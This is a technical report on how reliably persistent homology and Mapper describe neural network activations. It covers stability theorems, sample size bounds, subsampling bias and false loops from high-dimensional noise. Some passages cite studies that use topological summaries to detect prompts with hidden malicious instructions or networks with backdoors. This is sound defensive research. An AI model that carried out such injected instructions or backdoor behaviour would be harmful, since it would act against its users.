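# Reliability of persistent homology and other topological data analysis on neural network activations

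## What persistent homology and Mapper compute from activations

Topological data analysis methods describe the shape of a set of points, including how many separate pieces it has and whether it forms loops or encloses empty space. Chazal and Michel (2017), in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, date the start of the field to work on persistent homology by Edelsbrunner and co-workers in 2002 and by Zomorodian and Carlsson in 2005. Persistent homology lists the pieces, loops and voids in the data and the range of scales over which each is present. A second method, Mapper, draws the data as a graph. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, say these two tools have mattered most in the study of neural networks, and they count more papers on the internal representations of networks than on any other aspect.

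A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the vector of numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate. The resulting vector is the layer's activation for that input. In a language model, each layer produces one such vector for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a network with a layer 512 numbers wide processes 1,000 images, that layer produces 1,000 points in a 512-dimensional space. These points, together with a distance between them, form a point cloud. Its ambient dimension is 512, but the points may lie close to a curve or surface, which can be described locally with one or two coordinates. That smaller number is the intrinsic dimension.

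Activations in, say, 512 dimensions can't be viewed directly, and the usual projection to two dimensions can place distant points on top of each other or flatten a loop into a line. Persistent homology needs no projection. It uses only the distances between points, so the choice of axes does not affect the result. It also covers all scales at once, whereas ordinary clustering methods often require a threshold in advance. There was also an encouraging precedent in computer vision. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) describes an early finding that small patches of natural images lie near a Klein bottle, a closed surface that cannot sit in three-dimensional space without passing through itself and that would be hard to find in a scatter plot.

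### From points to loops

A finite set of points has no loops, so the points must be connected before any can appear. They are connected using simplices, which can be points, segments between two points, filled triangles on three, solid tetrahedra on four, and so on. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains every face of each of its simplices.

The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale r contains every group of points whose pairwise distances are all at most r. At r = 0 it consists of separate points (assuming no duplicates). As r grows, segments appear, then triangles and larger simplices, and nothing is removed. This nested sequence is the Vietoris–Rips filtration. Once r reaches the largest distance between any two points, a single simplex contains all the points and the filtration ends. The number of possible simplices grows quickly with the number of points. A cloud of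 1,000 points has about 166 million possible triangles, which is one reason analysts often work with a subsample.

Homology counts the holes in each complex. A set of segments forms a cycle, or closes up, when each point is an endpoint of an even number of them. A cycle that only runs around a patch of filled triangles does not surround a hole. The group H1 consists of the cycles, with two cycles treated as equal when they differ only by the edge of such a patch. Its dimension, the first Betti number β1, is the number of independent loops. The same construction gives H0 and β0, the number of connected components, one dimension down, and H2 and β2, the number of enclosed voids, one dimension up.

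Naitzat and colleagues list the Betti numbers (β0, β1, β2) of some familiar shapes. A sphere has (1, 0, 1) because it is in one piece, every loop on it can shrink to a point, and it encloses a void. The hollow surface of a torus (a doughnut) has (1, 2, 1), and a solid torus has (1, 1, 0). A circle also has (1, 1, 0), with one component, one loop and no void, so Betti numbers narrow down the possible shapes without identifying a single one.

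Persistent homology tracks these features through the filtration. The scale at which a feature appears is its birth, the scale at which it disappears is its death, and the difference is its persistence. A component disappears when it merges with another, a loop when triangles fill it, and a void when tetrahedra fill it. A barcode shows the births and deaths with one bar per feature. A persistence diagram shows the same information with one point per feature, whose coordinates are birth and death. Features with short persistence lie close to the diagonal, where birth equals death. Analysts commonly read long bars as structure and short bars as noise, but this rule of thumb needs a statistical test before it can support a finding.

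### Four corners of a square

Four points at the corners of a square with side 1 illustrate the whole computation. The complex starts as four separate points. It then changes at only two scales, because the distance between any two points is either 1 (a side) or √2, about 1.414 (a diagonal).

| Scale r | Segments | Filled triangles | β0 | β1 | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ r < 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
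| 1 ≤ r < √2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r ≥ √2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At scale 1 the four sides appear together and join the four components into one, so three components disappear and one remains permanently. The sides also form a cycle, because each corner is an endpoint of exactly two sides and cancels. There are no triangles yet to fill the cycle, so a loop appears.

At √2 the diagonals enter, and with them every triangle on three of the corners. Call the corners A, B, C and D in order. The triangles ABC and ACD share the diagonal AC. If one adds their edges, AC occurs twice and cancels, and what remains is the four sides of the square. The loop is now the edge of a filled patch and disappears. The four triangles together would enclose a void, but the solid tetrahedron on all four corners enters at the same scale and fills it at once. (A tetrahedron built on four points in a plane is no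 mistake. The complex records which points are close to each other and need not fit into the space the points came from.)

The H0 diagram thus has three points at (0, 1) and one for a component that never dies. The H1 diagram has a single point at (1, √2), with persistence √2 − 1, about 0.41. A lasting void requires more points. For example, the six points at distance 1 from the origin along three perpendicular axes enclose a void from scale √2 to scale 2.

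The columns for β0, β1 and β2 give the Betti curves of the square. A Betti curve gives the Betti number as a function of scale, and its value at r is the number of bars that contain r. A statement such as "these activations have one loop" therefore refers to a scale or range of scales, even if none is stated. The square has one loop only at scales between 1 and √2.

In this report, two points are joined when the distance between them is at most the scale, as in the definition by Chazal and Michel. Other papers grow a ball around each point and use its radius as the scale. Two balls touch when their centres are two radii apart, so every birth and death value is half as large. Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), who study persistence diagrams of noisy high-dimensional data, use the radius, and under their convention the loop of the square would last from 0.5 to about 0.71. The ratio of death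 to birth is the same under both conventions, but persistence is halved when the scale is the radius, so anyone comparing thresholds across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

### The stability theorem

The main mathematical argument for trusting persistence diagrams is that small errors in the measured points change the diagrams only slightly. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) gives a short proof that covers finite point clouds and a wide class of infinite sets.

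The statement involves two distances. The Hausdorff distance between point clouds X and Y is the smallest number δ such that every point of X has a point of Y within δ, and every point of Y has a point of X within δ. The bottleneck distance compares diagrams. One pairs each point of one diagram with a point of the other, or with the diagonal if no good partner exists. The cost of a pair is the shift in birth or the shift in death, whichever is larger, and a point paired with the diagonal costs half its persistence. The bottleneck distance is the cost of the worst pair under the best possible pairing. The theorem then says that, in each homology dimension,

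$$d_B\big(\mathrm{dgm}(X), \mathrm{dgm}(Y)\big) \le 2\, d_H(X, Y).$$

Chazal and colleagues prove a stronger bound, with the Gromov–Hausdorff distance on the right-hand side. This is the smallest Hausdorff distance that can be reached by moving the two clouds without changing any distance within either of them, so it is never larger than the original Hausdorff distance.

The factor of 2 arises because moving every point by at most ε can change the distance between two points by up to 2ε. Any simplex present at scale r before the move is therefore present by scale r + 2ε after it, and vice versa. The proof shows that births and deaths also shift by at most 2ε. The factor cannot be smaller in general, because if two points at distance 1 each move ε directly away from each other, the scale at which they merge rises by exactly 2ε.

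If each corner of the square moves by at most 0.05, the loop must appear by scale 1.1 and last until at least about 1.31. More generally, a feature with persistence p cannot vanish as long as the Hausdorff distance between the two clouds is below p/4, so the square's loop survives displacements of up to about 0.10.

This guarantee also applies when X is the unknown continuous shape behind the data and Y is a sample from it. If every sample point lies within ε of the shape and every point of the shape lies within ε of a sample point, the sample's diagram lies within 2ε of the shape's. But ε is usually unknown. A researcher who has 1,000 activations and no independent knowledge of the set they came from cannot determine ε, so they cannot tell how close the two diagrams must be.

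Outliers are a further weakness, since a single stray point can make the Hausdorff distance large. For example, adding a fifth point at the centre of the square removes the loop, which was the only feature in H1. The new point lies about 0.71 from each corner, so it is already connected to all four when the sides appear at scale 1. Each side then immediately completes a triangle with the centre, and the triangles fill the square. The theorem still holds, because its bound on the shift in births and deaths is about 1.41 here.

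The guarantee also applies only to whole diagrams, not to Betti numbers at one fixed scale. Enlarging the square by one per cent hardly changes the diagram, but at scale 1 the cloud goes from one component and one loop to four components and no loop. In a more extreme example from Chazal and colleagues, two parallel segments of length 1, one unit apart, have infinitely many independent loops at scale exactly 1 and at no other scale.

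The inequality holds in only one direction, so clouds with similar diagrams can still have different shapes. Three points in a row with gaps of 1 and the three corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1 have identical diagrams, because in both cases two components disappear at scale 1 and no loop appears. Similar diagrams are therefore weak evidence for similar clouds. The inequality also can't identify which features are meaningful, since it holds equally for random points, whose diagrams often contain loops. Finally, it guarantees similar diagrams only when the points move a little, and noise in hundreds of dimensions can move every point so far that the diagram stops being a reliable description, as Hiraoka and colleagues show.

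### Mapper

Mapper, which Singh and co-workers introduced in 2007, summarizes data as a graph instead of a list of scales. The analyst chooses a function that gives each point a number, such as its position along the direction of greatest variance, and covers the function's range with overlapping intervals. Within each interval, a clustering method groups the points. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes when their clusters share points, which can happen because the intervals overlap. For points around a circle, with horizontal position as the function, the leftmost and rightmost intervals give one cluster each and those in between give two, an upper and a lower arc, so the graph is a ring. Analysts look for such rings and for branches, then examine the data points in them. Chazal and Michel warn that small changes to the intervals may change the graph a great deal.

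### Three kinds of claim

Papers that apply these methods to activations make three kinds of claims, and good evidence for one kind can be nearly useless for another.

Some claims are about shape, such as that the activations lie on a ring, on a torus, or in a single piece without holes. Naitzat and colleagues treat each class of inputs as a sample from a manifold (a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue) and report that a well-trained network nearly always reduces its Betti numbers to those of a solid ball, which has one component and no holes. They also tell readers who skip the technical part that sampled points give a reliable estimate of the Betti numbers. Claims about shape depend on that reliability, which requires a sample dense enough for the feature in question, noise that is small relative to the feature, a scale chosen independently of the result, and evidence that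 data without the feature would rarely produce a bar as long.

Other claims are only that two sets of activations differ. Ballester and colleagues describe work that uses topological summaries to detect adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead a network, or to recognise networks with a hidden backdoor. The loops need not be real for this purpose, as long as the summaries differ between the two conditions by more than they vary within each, on data that wasn't used to choose the method. But success at telling conditions apart is no evidence about shape, and it may not even be evidence that topology was needed. A square with side 2 has its loop from 2 to about 2.83, so its diagram differs from that of the unit square. A classifier could separate the two diagrams without error, but both shapes are squares, and measuring their sides would also separate them. A claim that the topology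 differs therefore needs a comparison against plain measurements such as the average distance between points.

The remaining claims are that a Mapper graph shows how the activations are organised and that its branches correspond to something in the network. Their reliability depends on whether the same branches appear with other reasonable intervals, other clustering settings and a fresh sample of inputs, and on whether nodes far apart in the graph contain activations far apart in the layer. A graph can look convincing and fail both checks. The stability theorem does not address either check, because it concerns persistence diagrams.

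## Choosing the points: what to sample and how many

An analysis of activations starts from a table with one row per input and one column per neuron (a single coordinate of the layer). Treating the rows as points gives one point per input, as in the clouds described so far. Treating the columns as points gives one point per neuron, in 1,000 dimensions if there are 1,000 inputs. Both clouds have persistence diagrams, but a loop among inputs is a different finding from a loop among neurons.

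### What a loop means for each kind of point

In a language model, researchers who want one point per prompt usually take the activation of the last token, because it can depend on every earlier token. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, do this for six models to compare ordinary prompts with prompts containing a hidden malicious instruction. A loop in a cloud of these points would mean that the prompts vary gradually along a closed path. Prompts about times of day could form such a loop, since 11 p.m. is close to midnight and midnight is close to 1 a.m. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, also use one point per input, in classification networks, but they compute only H0. They want to know whether a layer separates the classes, and they point out that a loop would describe the shape of a single class's cloud rather than the separation between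 classes.

The points can also be all the tokens of a single prompt. *TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this cloud to recognise questions that are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. A loop in the cloud means that the tokens of one question lie around a gap, but it's hard to say what that means for the question. The paper's theoretical result assumes rather than derives that one class of questions with several valid answers produces such a loop.

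This choice also makes the sample size depend on prompt length. As Jiang and colleagues note, T distinct token vectors always give T − 1 finite H0 bars, whose lengths are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree (the shortest network of segments that connects all the points). As more points fill the same two-dimensional region, these edges shrink roughly as 1/√T. A 40-token question would therefore have a mean H0 persistence about 30 per cent below that of a 20-token question, even if both filled the same region. A comparison between ambiguous and clear questions needs questions of similar length.

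When each point is a neuron, the meaning of a loop depends on which numbers describe the neuron. In a second analysis, Fay and colleagues take one prompt and plot each neuron's activation in one layer against its activation in a later layer. A layer 4,096 numbers wide gives 4,096 points. Most lie near the diagonal, because activations in consecutive layers are strongly correlated. A loop in this plot is an empty patch surrounded by neurons, some of which changed their value between the two layers. If the coordinates are a neuron's responses to many inputs, a loop means that the responses change gradually from neuron to neuron around a ring, as they would if each neuron responded most to one compass direction. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons by their weights. It proves that training with sufficiently small steps preserves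 the topology of this set of points, though not necessarily the topology of the activations. Neurons that start on a circle therefore stay on a circle, possibly a deformed one.

Attention heads, the units of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others, can also serve as points. Each head can be described by its pattern of attention over a fixed text. A loop would then mean that the patterns change gradually from one head to the next in a circular order. A model has a fixed number of heads and neurons, so one with 32 layers of 32 heads provides only 1,024 heads to sample. Researchers can usually add more prompts or images, so they have to decide how many are enough.

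### How many points a shape requires

*Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, 2008) proves the classical theorem on how many points to sample. The theorem applies to a smooth manifold M of dimension k that is bounded and has no edge, such as a circle or a sphere. If n points are drawn independently and uniformly from M and a ball of radius ε is placed around each, the union of the balls has the same homology as M with high probability, provided ε is small enough and n is large enough.

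How small the balls must be depends on the reach τ of M. This is the largest distance such that every point closer than τ to M has only one nearest point on M. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because only its centre has more than one nearest point. A ring that bends back until two of its sections are 0.1 apart has a reach of at most 0.05, because a point midway between the sections is equally close to both. Balls that are too large would bridge this gap and create a false loop. The theorem requires ε < τ/2, and it guarantees the correct homology with probability above 1 − δ when

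$$n > \beta_1\left(\ln \beta_2 + \ln \tfrac{1}{\delta}\right), \qquad \beta_1 = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)}{\cos^k\theta_1\,\mathrm{vol}(B^k_{\varepsilon/4})}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)}{\cos^k\theta_2\,\mathrm{vol}(B^k_{\varepsilon/8})},$$

where $B^k_s$ is a k-dimensional ball of radius s, sin θ₁ = ε/8τ and sin θ₂ = ε/16τ. The cosines are close to 1 and matter little. β₁ is roughly the volume of M measured in small balls, and the logarithms are the price of random sampling, which hits some parts of M many times before it hits others at all.

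The intrinsic dimension k appears in the formula as an exponent, so if the reach falls by a factor of 10 while the volume stays the same, the required sample grows by a factor of at least 10^k. The ambient dimension does not appear in the formula, so having hundreds of activation coordinates does not in itself increase the required sample.

The theorem also has a version for noisy points, provided that none of them lies further from M than (3 − 2√2)τ, or about 0.17τ. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can exceed this limit, and in many dimensions it typically does so even when the noise in each coordinate is small. For example, a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 512 coordinates typically moves a point by about 0.23, while the limit for a circle of radius 1 is about 0.17.

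A Vietoris–Rips complex approximates a union of balls. The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale r is contained in the complex that records which balls of radius r overlap, and that complex is contained in the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale 2r. A loop in the Vietoris–Rips complex that lasts beyond twice its birth scale must therefore also exist in the union of balls.

### How fast the diagram converges

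The theorem of Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger requires an analyst to know the reach and choose a ball radius. Chazal, Glisse and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis*, avoid both by asking how far the whole diagram of the sample is from the true one. They draw n points independently from a distribution and compare the diagram of these points with that of the support, the smallest closed set that contains all the probability. They assume that a ball of radius r around any point of the support has a probability of at least a·r^b (or 1, once a·r^b exceeds 1). The exponent b acts as an intrinsic dimension: for points spread evenly over a surface, b is 2. The expected bottleneck distance then satisfies

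$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_B\big] \le C\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{1/b},$$

where C depends only on a and b. They also prove that no other way of estimating the diagram does better in the worst case, apart from the logarithm.

The exponent arises because the sample must cover the support. By the stability theorem, the diagram is accurate to within 2r if every point of the support has a sample point within r. Covering the support with balls of radius r/2 takes on the order of 1/r^b balls, and each ball may have probability as small as a constant times r^b. Hitting every ball at random takes on the order of (1/r^b)·ln(1/r) draws, with the logarithm coming from the extra draws needed to hit the last few. Solving for r gives the bound.

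Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 2^b times as many points, which is 4 times as many when b is 2 and 1,024 times as many when b is 10. With the logarithm included, going from 1,000 activations to a million when b is 10 reduces the bound by a factor of only about 1.9.

The table applies both results to spheres of radius 1. The figures for the theorem of Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger use ε = 0.5, the upper limit, and a failure probability of 5 per cent.

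| Dimension of the sphere | Points that guarantee the correct homology | Increase in sample size that halves the error of the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (circle) | about 175 | 2 times |
| 2 (ordinary sphere) | about 2,600 | 4 times |
| 5 | about 3.6 million | 32 times |
| 10 | about 290 billion | 1,024 times |

The sample sizes in the middle column are sufficient, but smaller samples can also work. For example, six well-placed points are enough to show the void of an ordinary sphere. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller samples, however, so a researcher who uses one needs other evidence that the result is right.

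Noise makes the guaranteed convergence rate much slower. For n points with Gaussian noise, Chazal and Michel cite an error bound of order (log n)^(−1/2). Halving that bound requires multiplying log n by 4, so a sample of 1,000 points would have to grow to 1,000^4, or a trillion.

Activations also rarely meet the assumptions. The prompts in a benchmark may come from a few templates, so they are not independent draws, and some parts of the support may rarely be sampled. In the theory, a rare region makes the constant a small, and the number of points needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/a. If prompts about the early morning are a hundred times rarer than the others, closing a ring of hours takes about a hundred times as many prompts as it would if the hours were sampled evenly.

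### Computing cost and subsamples

Researchers often can't compute a diagram from all the points they have. The complete Vietoris–Rips complex on n points can contain on the order of 2^n simplices. An analysis of loops needs only triangles and smaller simplices, but 4,096 points still have about 11 billion possible triangles, and an analysis of voids adds about 12 trillion tetrahedra. Doubling the sample multiplies the number of triangles by about 8 and the number of tetrahedra by about 16. Modern software avoids storing most of these simplices, but the growth still limits the practical sample size. Fay and colleagues, who used a GPU version of the program Ripser, report that they could not compute the barcode of either full dataset, so they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations from each condition.

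*Subsampling Methods for Persistent Homology* (Chazal, Fasy and colleagues, 2014) provides the theory behind this approach. The method draws n subsamples of m points each, converts each subsample's persistence diagram into a curve called a persistence landscape, and averages the curves. To build a landscape, one draws a tent over each bar, with a peak half as high as the bar is long. The first landscape function is the upper outline of all the tents. One can average landscapes point by point, but there is no simple equivalent for diagrams.

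The average landscape is an unbiased estimate of the expected landscape of a sample of m points, but a biased estimate of the full set's landscape, because a sample leaves gaps that the full set does not have. Taking more subsamples reduces the random error of the average, which falls as 1/√n, but does not change the bias, which is at most of order (log m/m)^(1/b).

For example, a full circle of radius 1 has a loop with birth 0 and death √3, about 1.73. In a random sample, the loop appears only when the distance scale reaches the largest gap between neighbouring points. That gap averages about 0.56 for 50 uniformly drawn points and about 0.09 for 500. Averaging the birth over 10,000 subsamples of 50 points therefore gives about 0.56 with a tiny error bar, although the true value is 0.

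Chazal and colleagues suggest taking n subsamples, with n of order (m/log m)^(2/b), which makes the random error about as small as the bias. With m = 4,096 points per subsample, this is about 490 when b is 2, but only about 3.5 when b is 10. The constants are unknown, so these are not recommended numbers. But for data of high intrinsic dimension, the bias probably dominates after only a few subsamples, and larger subsamples are then a better use of computing time than more of them.

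The bias matters less when comparing two conditions, as long as both use the same m. The subsampling paper compares three-dimensional models of a camel, an elephant, a flamingo and a lion in this way, using 100 subsamples of 300 points from shapes with between 7,000 and 40,000 points. It also proves that two average landscapes can differ only if the underlying distributions differ, but distributions can differ in density alone. If activations cover the same ring in two conditions, evenly in the first but more densely on one half in the second, the supports are identical. Samples of 300 points will still tend to have larger gaps in the second condition, so the average landscapes will differ because of a real difference in density, not a change of shape.

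### Overlapping subsamples are not independent observations

The theory treats the subsamples as independent draws from a distribution. When a researcher draws them from a fixed dataset, that distribution is the dataset, with equal probability for each point. An error bar computed from the subsamples then describes uncertainty about that dataset and can greatly understate the uncertainty about new inputs. If each subsample contains all the available points, every result is identical and the error bar is zero, even if the dataset has only 50 points.

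Subsamples can overlap heavily, as they do in the study by Fay and colleagues. For each condition, the study takes 64 subsamples of 4,096 points, or 262,144 draws. The test set for malicious instructions has just over 62,000 examples across both conditions, so each activation enters more than four subsamples on average. If the two conditions were equally large, any two subsamples from the same condition would share about 540 points. The whole dataset would yield only about 15 disjoint subsamples of this size, but the analysis uses 128.

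Overlap also weakens a test on held-out data. Fay and colleagues train a classifier on summaries of 70 per cent of the subsamples and test it on the remaining 30 per cent. The same activation can appear in both a training subsample and a test subsample, so a high score may not carry over to new prompts. To avoid this, researchers can divide the prompts into training and test sets before drawing any subsamples, keeping prompts built from the same template or source text in the same set. Tokens from one prompt share a context, so 5,000 tokens from 100 prompts are not 5,000 independent points. Resampling whole prompts therefore gives a safer error bar than resampling individual tokens.

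### Outliers and selected points

Averaging over subsamples helps against rare outliers. Suppose that one of 10,000 points lies at the centre of a ring and fills the loop early. It affects every analysis of the full cloud, but only 3 per cent of subsamples of 300 points contain it, so it hardly changes the average. If 5 per cent of the points are outliers, practically every subsample contains some and averaging no longer helps. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, write that points in the middle of a ring are mainly a problem in low dimensions. With noise in many dimensions, the middle stays empty, but the loop is still lost because all distances become similar.

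Some methods of choosing a subsample tend to pick outliers. A common one starts from a single point and repeatedly adds the point furthest from those already chosen. This covers the cloud with few points, but isolated points are among the first it selects. Chazal and colleagues also consider drawing many subsamples and keeping the one with the smallest Hausdorff distance to the full set. This can have a smaller error than averaging when the data are clean. When there are outliers, however, it tends to keep subsamples that include them, unlike averaging, because those subsamples match the full cloud better.

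Analysts may also filter the data beforehand, for example by keeping only the most active points, as researchers have done with recordings of grid cells in the brain. Filtering can create a loop that was not in the original data. Suppose the points come from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin, with standard deviation σ in each direction, so that the cloud is densest in the middle and has no hole. Keeping only the half of the points furthest from the origin empties a disc of radius 1.18σ, and a large sample will then show a loop that lasts until a scale of about 2σ. Analysts have to apply the same filter to the null model, or they will mistake this hole for a discovery.

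Filtering by density removes points in sparse regions, which may be noise or the rare part of a real structure. If a thin bridge connects two clusters, the filter can remove the bridge and turn one component into two. If the filter removes a 60-degree arc from a circle of radius 1, the birth of the loop is delayed to scale 1, and if it removes an arc of 120 degrees or more, the loop never appears. Chazal and colleagues stress that the diagram they estimate describes the support of the distribution and not its density. A density filter changes the support and therefore the true diagram, so a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the diagram of the filtered data.

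### Repeating the analysis at several sample sizes

The intrinsic dimension and reach of a set of activations are usually unknown, so researchers can rarely use the theorems to determine whether 1,000 points are enough. In practice, they can repeat the analysis at several sample sizes, such as 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 points, and plot the birth and death of the feature of interest at each size. For a clean circle, the birth falls towards 0 as the sample grows, while the death stays near 1.73. For the short-lived loops in a filled two-dimensional patch, births and deaths both shrink by about half with every fourfold increase in the sample. The number of these loops also grows, so raw loop counts are not comparable between clouds of different sizes.

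Fay and colleagues ran a version of this check on one layer of the language model Mistral 7B. They summarised each barcode with 41 statistics and measured the distances between summaries, both within each condition and between the two. As the subsamples grew, summaries from the same condition moved closer together and the two conditions moved further apart. The between-condition results were nearly the same for 1,000 and 1,500 points, which they took as a sign of convergence.

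That is reasonable evidence that the contrast between the conditions does not depend on the exact sample size. It is much weaker evidence that the diagrams have converged, because the two sizes are so close. If b were 10, the theoretical error would be only 3 or 4 per cent smaller at 1,500 points than at 1,000, so the curves would nearly coincide even if a large error remained. A wider range of sizes helps, but at b = 10 even a sixteenfold increase reduces the error by only about a quarter. The check works best for sets of low intrinsic dimension, where diagrams that have not converged still change visibly from one size to the next.

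Athreya and Rosen repeated their analysis on 10 equally sized samples of inputs, which shows how much the result varies from sample to sample. This repetition doesn't show whether the samples are large enough, because samples that are all too small can agree closely and share the same bias.

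## Why noise in many dimensions hides loops and creates false ones

Even if noise is small in each coordinate, across hundreds of coordinates it can move points further from a shape than the theorem of Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger allows. It also changes every distance used to build the filtration.

### How noise makes all distances similar

Take two points at distance δ and add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s to each of their d coordinates. In each coordinate, the difference between the two noise values has variance 2s². Adding up the coordinates gives an expected squared distance of

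$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] = \delta^2 + 2s^2d.$$

So on average, the noise adds the same amount to the squared distance between two close points as between two distant ones. The amount varies from pair to pair, and Damrich and colleagues calculate the variance of Δ² as 8s²(s²d + δ²).

For a circle of radius 1 with s = 0.25 and d = 50, the noise term added to each squared distance averages 6.25. Two neighbours, whose true distance is almost 0, typically end up 2.5 apart. Two opposite points, whose true distance is 2, typically end up √10.25, or about 3.2, apart. The gap between the shortest and longest typical distances therefore shrinks from 2 to about 0.7. The noise term has a standard deviation of about 1.25, which is large compared with the true squared distances of 0 to 4. A pair with a squared distance of 7.5 could be two neighbours with noise one standard deviation above average, or two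 points with average noise and a true distance of 1.1.

The table shows the same circle and the same s in other dimensions. A typical distance here is the square root of the expected squared distance.

| Dimensions d | Added to each squared distance | Typical distance of neighbours | Typical distance of opposite points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 2.55 | 0.97 |
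| 50 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 62.5 | 7.91 | 8.15 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 22.63 | 22.72 | 0.09 |

Individual distances scatter around these values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 to 0.35 in every row, because the scatter in distances between neighbours approaches s for large d. But the difference between the typical distance to a neighbour and to an opposite point shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. At 500 dimensions this difference is no larger than the scatter, and at 4,096 it is about a third of the scatter. Statisticians call this distance concentration.

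### From similar distances to false loops

These typical distances are not the births and deaths of the loop. If the noise added exactly 6.25 to every squared distance, the order of the distances would not change, so the same simplices would enter in the same order. The loop's birth would move from about 0 to 2.5 and its death from √3 to √9.25, or about 3.04. Its persistence would fall from 1.73 to 0.54, but it would still be the only long bar.

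Real noise varies, which changes the order in which points connect. With 1,000 points on the circle, each point has about 80 others within an arc of 0.25 on either side, and the nearest of these will typically be about 2 away rather than 2.5, so neighbours start to connect well before the typical distance. But there are also about 50,000 pairs of nearly opposite points, and by chance the closest few will be about 2 apart as well. Segments then cross the circle while many true neighbours remain unconnected. A segment between two points already in the same component creates an additional loop, unless it immediately completes a triangle.

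Four points are enough to create a false loop. The square in the first section has a loop because its four sides are shorter than both of its diagonals. Any four points have six distances, which form three opposite pairs, and a loop appears whenever the two longest distances form one of these pairs. If the six distances varied independently around a common value, this would happen one time in five. Other points fill many of these loops soon after they appear, but a large cloud contains very many such sets of four. *Topological data analysis using persistent discrete homology* (2025) describes false features arising in the same way in data whose dissimilarities need not obey the rules of a distance, because noise creates many closed paths of four segments and the Vietoris–Rips complex fills only those with three.

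### The noisy circle in experiments

Damrich and colleagues tested how much noise persistent homology can tolerate and still detect a loop. They drew 1,000 points uniformly from a circle of radius 1, embedded the circle in spaces of 2 to 50 dimensions, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation s between 0 and 0.35, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Their score is the difference in length between the longest and second-longest H1 bars, divided by the length of the longest. It is close to 1 when one loop stands out and close to 0 when the two longest bars are about equal. They set the score to 0 when no bar's death was at least 1.25 times its birth.

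In 50 dimensions, the score with Euclidean distances fell to 0 at about s = 0.2. With s fixed at 0.25, no persistent loop appeared above about 30 dimensions. The total noise, s²d, is nearly the same at both limits: 2 at the first and about 1.9 at the second, when the squared radius is 1. If the same total set the limit in wider layers, the limit for s would be about 0.06 in 512 dimensions and 0.02 in 4,096. These limits are probably somewhat too strict, because the noise term varies less from pair to pair when the same total is spread over more coordinates.

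The failure also appears in the persistence diagrams, to which the 1.25 rule does not apply. In 50 dimensions, the point for the true loop moves into the cloud of points for false loops as the noise increases. The rule might still explain some of the zeros. In the calculation with a constant addition of 6.25, the ratio of death to birth is 1.22, so the rule would reject a loop that was still the only long bar.

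In two dimensions, detecting the loop fails for a different reason. With s = 0.25, about 15 of the 1,000 points land within 0.5 of the centre and help to fill the hole early. Damrich and colleagues observed that more noise in two dimensions made the loop die earlier but left its birth unchanged. In 20 dimensions more noise delayed the birth, and in 50 it delayed both birth and death. A typical point in 50 dimensions lies about 2 from the centre, and the standard deviation of that distance is about 0.2, so practically no points land near the centre. Removing outliers would therefore do almost nothing in 50 dimensions, although it would help in two.

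The data still contain the ring. The variance is about 0.56 along each of the two directions of the circle's plane, nine times the 0.06 along each of the other 48. However, Euclidean distance counts all 50 directions equally, and the other 48 together contribute three times the variance of the noiseless circle. A method that finds the plane first, or that uses only each point's nearest neighbours, can therefore recover the loop, so the choice of distance matters. *Topological Steering* (2026) describes reducing the dimension before computing persistence as usual for activations, but gives the growing number of simplices as the reason, not noise.

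Damrich and colleagues included a sphere in their tests, whose surface has no loop, and none of the distances they tried produced a persistent loop on it. This is reassuring for an analyst who reports only bars that clearly stand out, but much less so for one who counts every bar, including the short ones that noise produces. In their measurements of gene activity in single cells, where the cell cycle should produce a loop, the longest bar for some combinations of dataset and distance belonged to a loop that was probably wrong. They noticed this only by looking at which cells lay on the loop.

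### The limit of many dimensions

Hiraoka and colleagues consider a fixed number of points as the number of dimensions, d, grows without limit. Only a fixed number of coordinates carry structure, and the rest contain only noise. The noise must be independent and identically distributed across points and coordinates, but it need not be Gaussian. They prove that every distance between two points then equals s√(2d), where s is the standard deviation of the noise, plus a random remainder that stays bounded as d grows. The remainder becomes negligible relative to the distances, so the points, after rescaling, approach the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle in which all pairs of corners are equally far apart.

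A regular simplex has no loops at any scale in the Vietoris–Rips filtration. Its corners are separate until the scale reaches the distance between any two of them, when all the segments, triangles and larger simplices enter together. Hiraoka and colleagues use ball radii as scales, so their values need doubling to match the distances used here. *Persistence-Based Statistics for Detecting Structural Changes in High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2025) notes that standard software such as Gudhi also uses distances.

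After this conversion, the longest finite H0 bar has length s√(2d), again up to a bounded remainder, regardless of the clusters in the original data. In H1 and above, births and deaths move to larger scales as d grows, but the lengths of the bars stay bounded, so the ratio of death to birth approaches 1.

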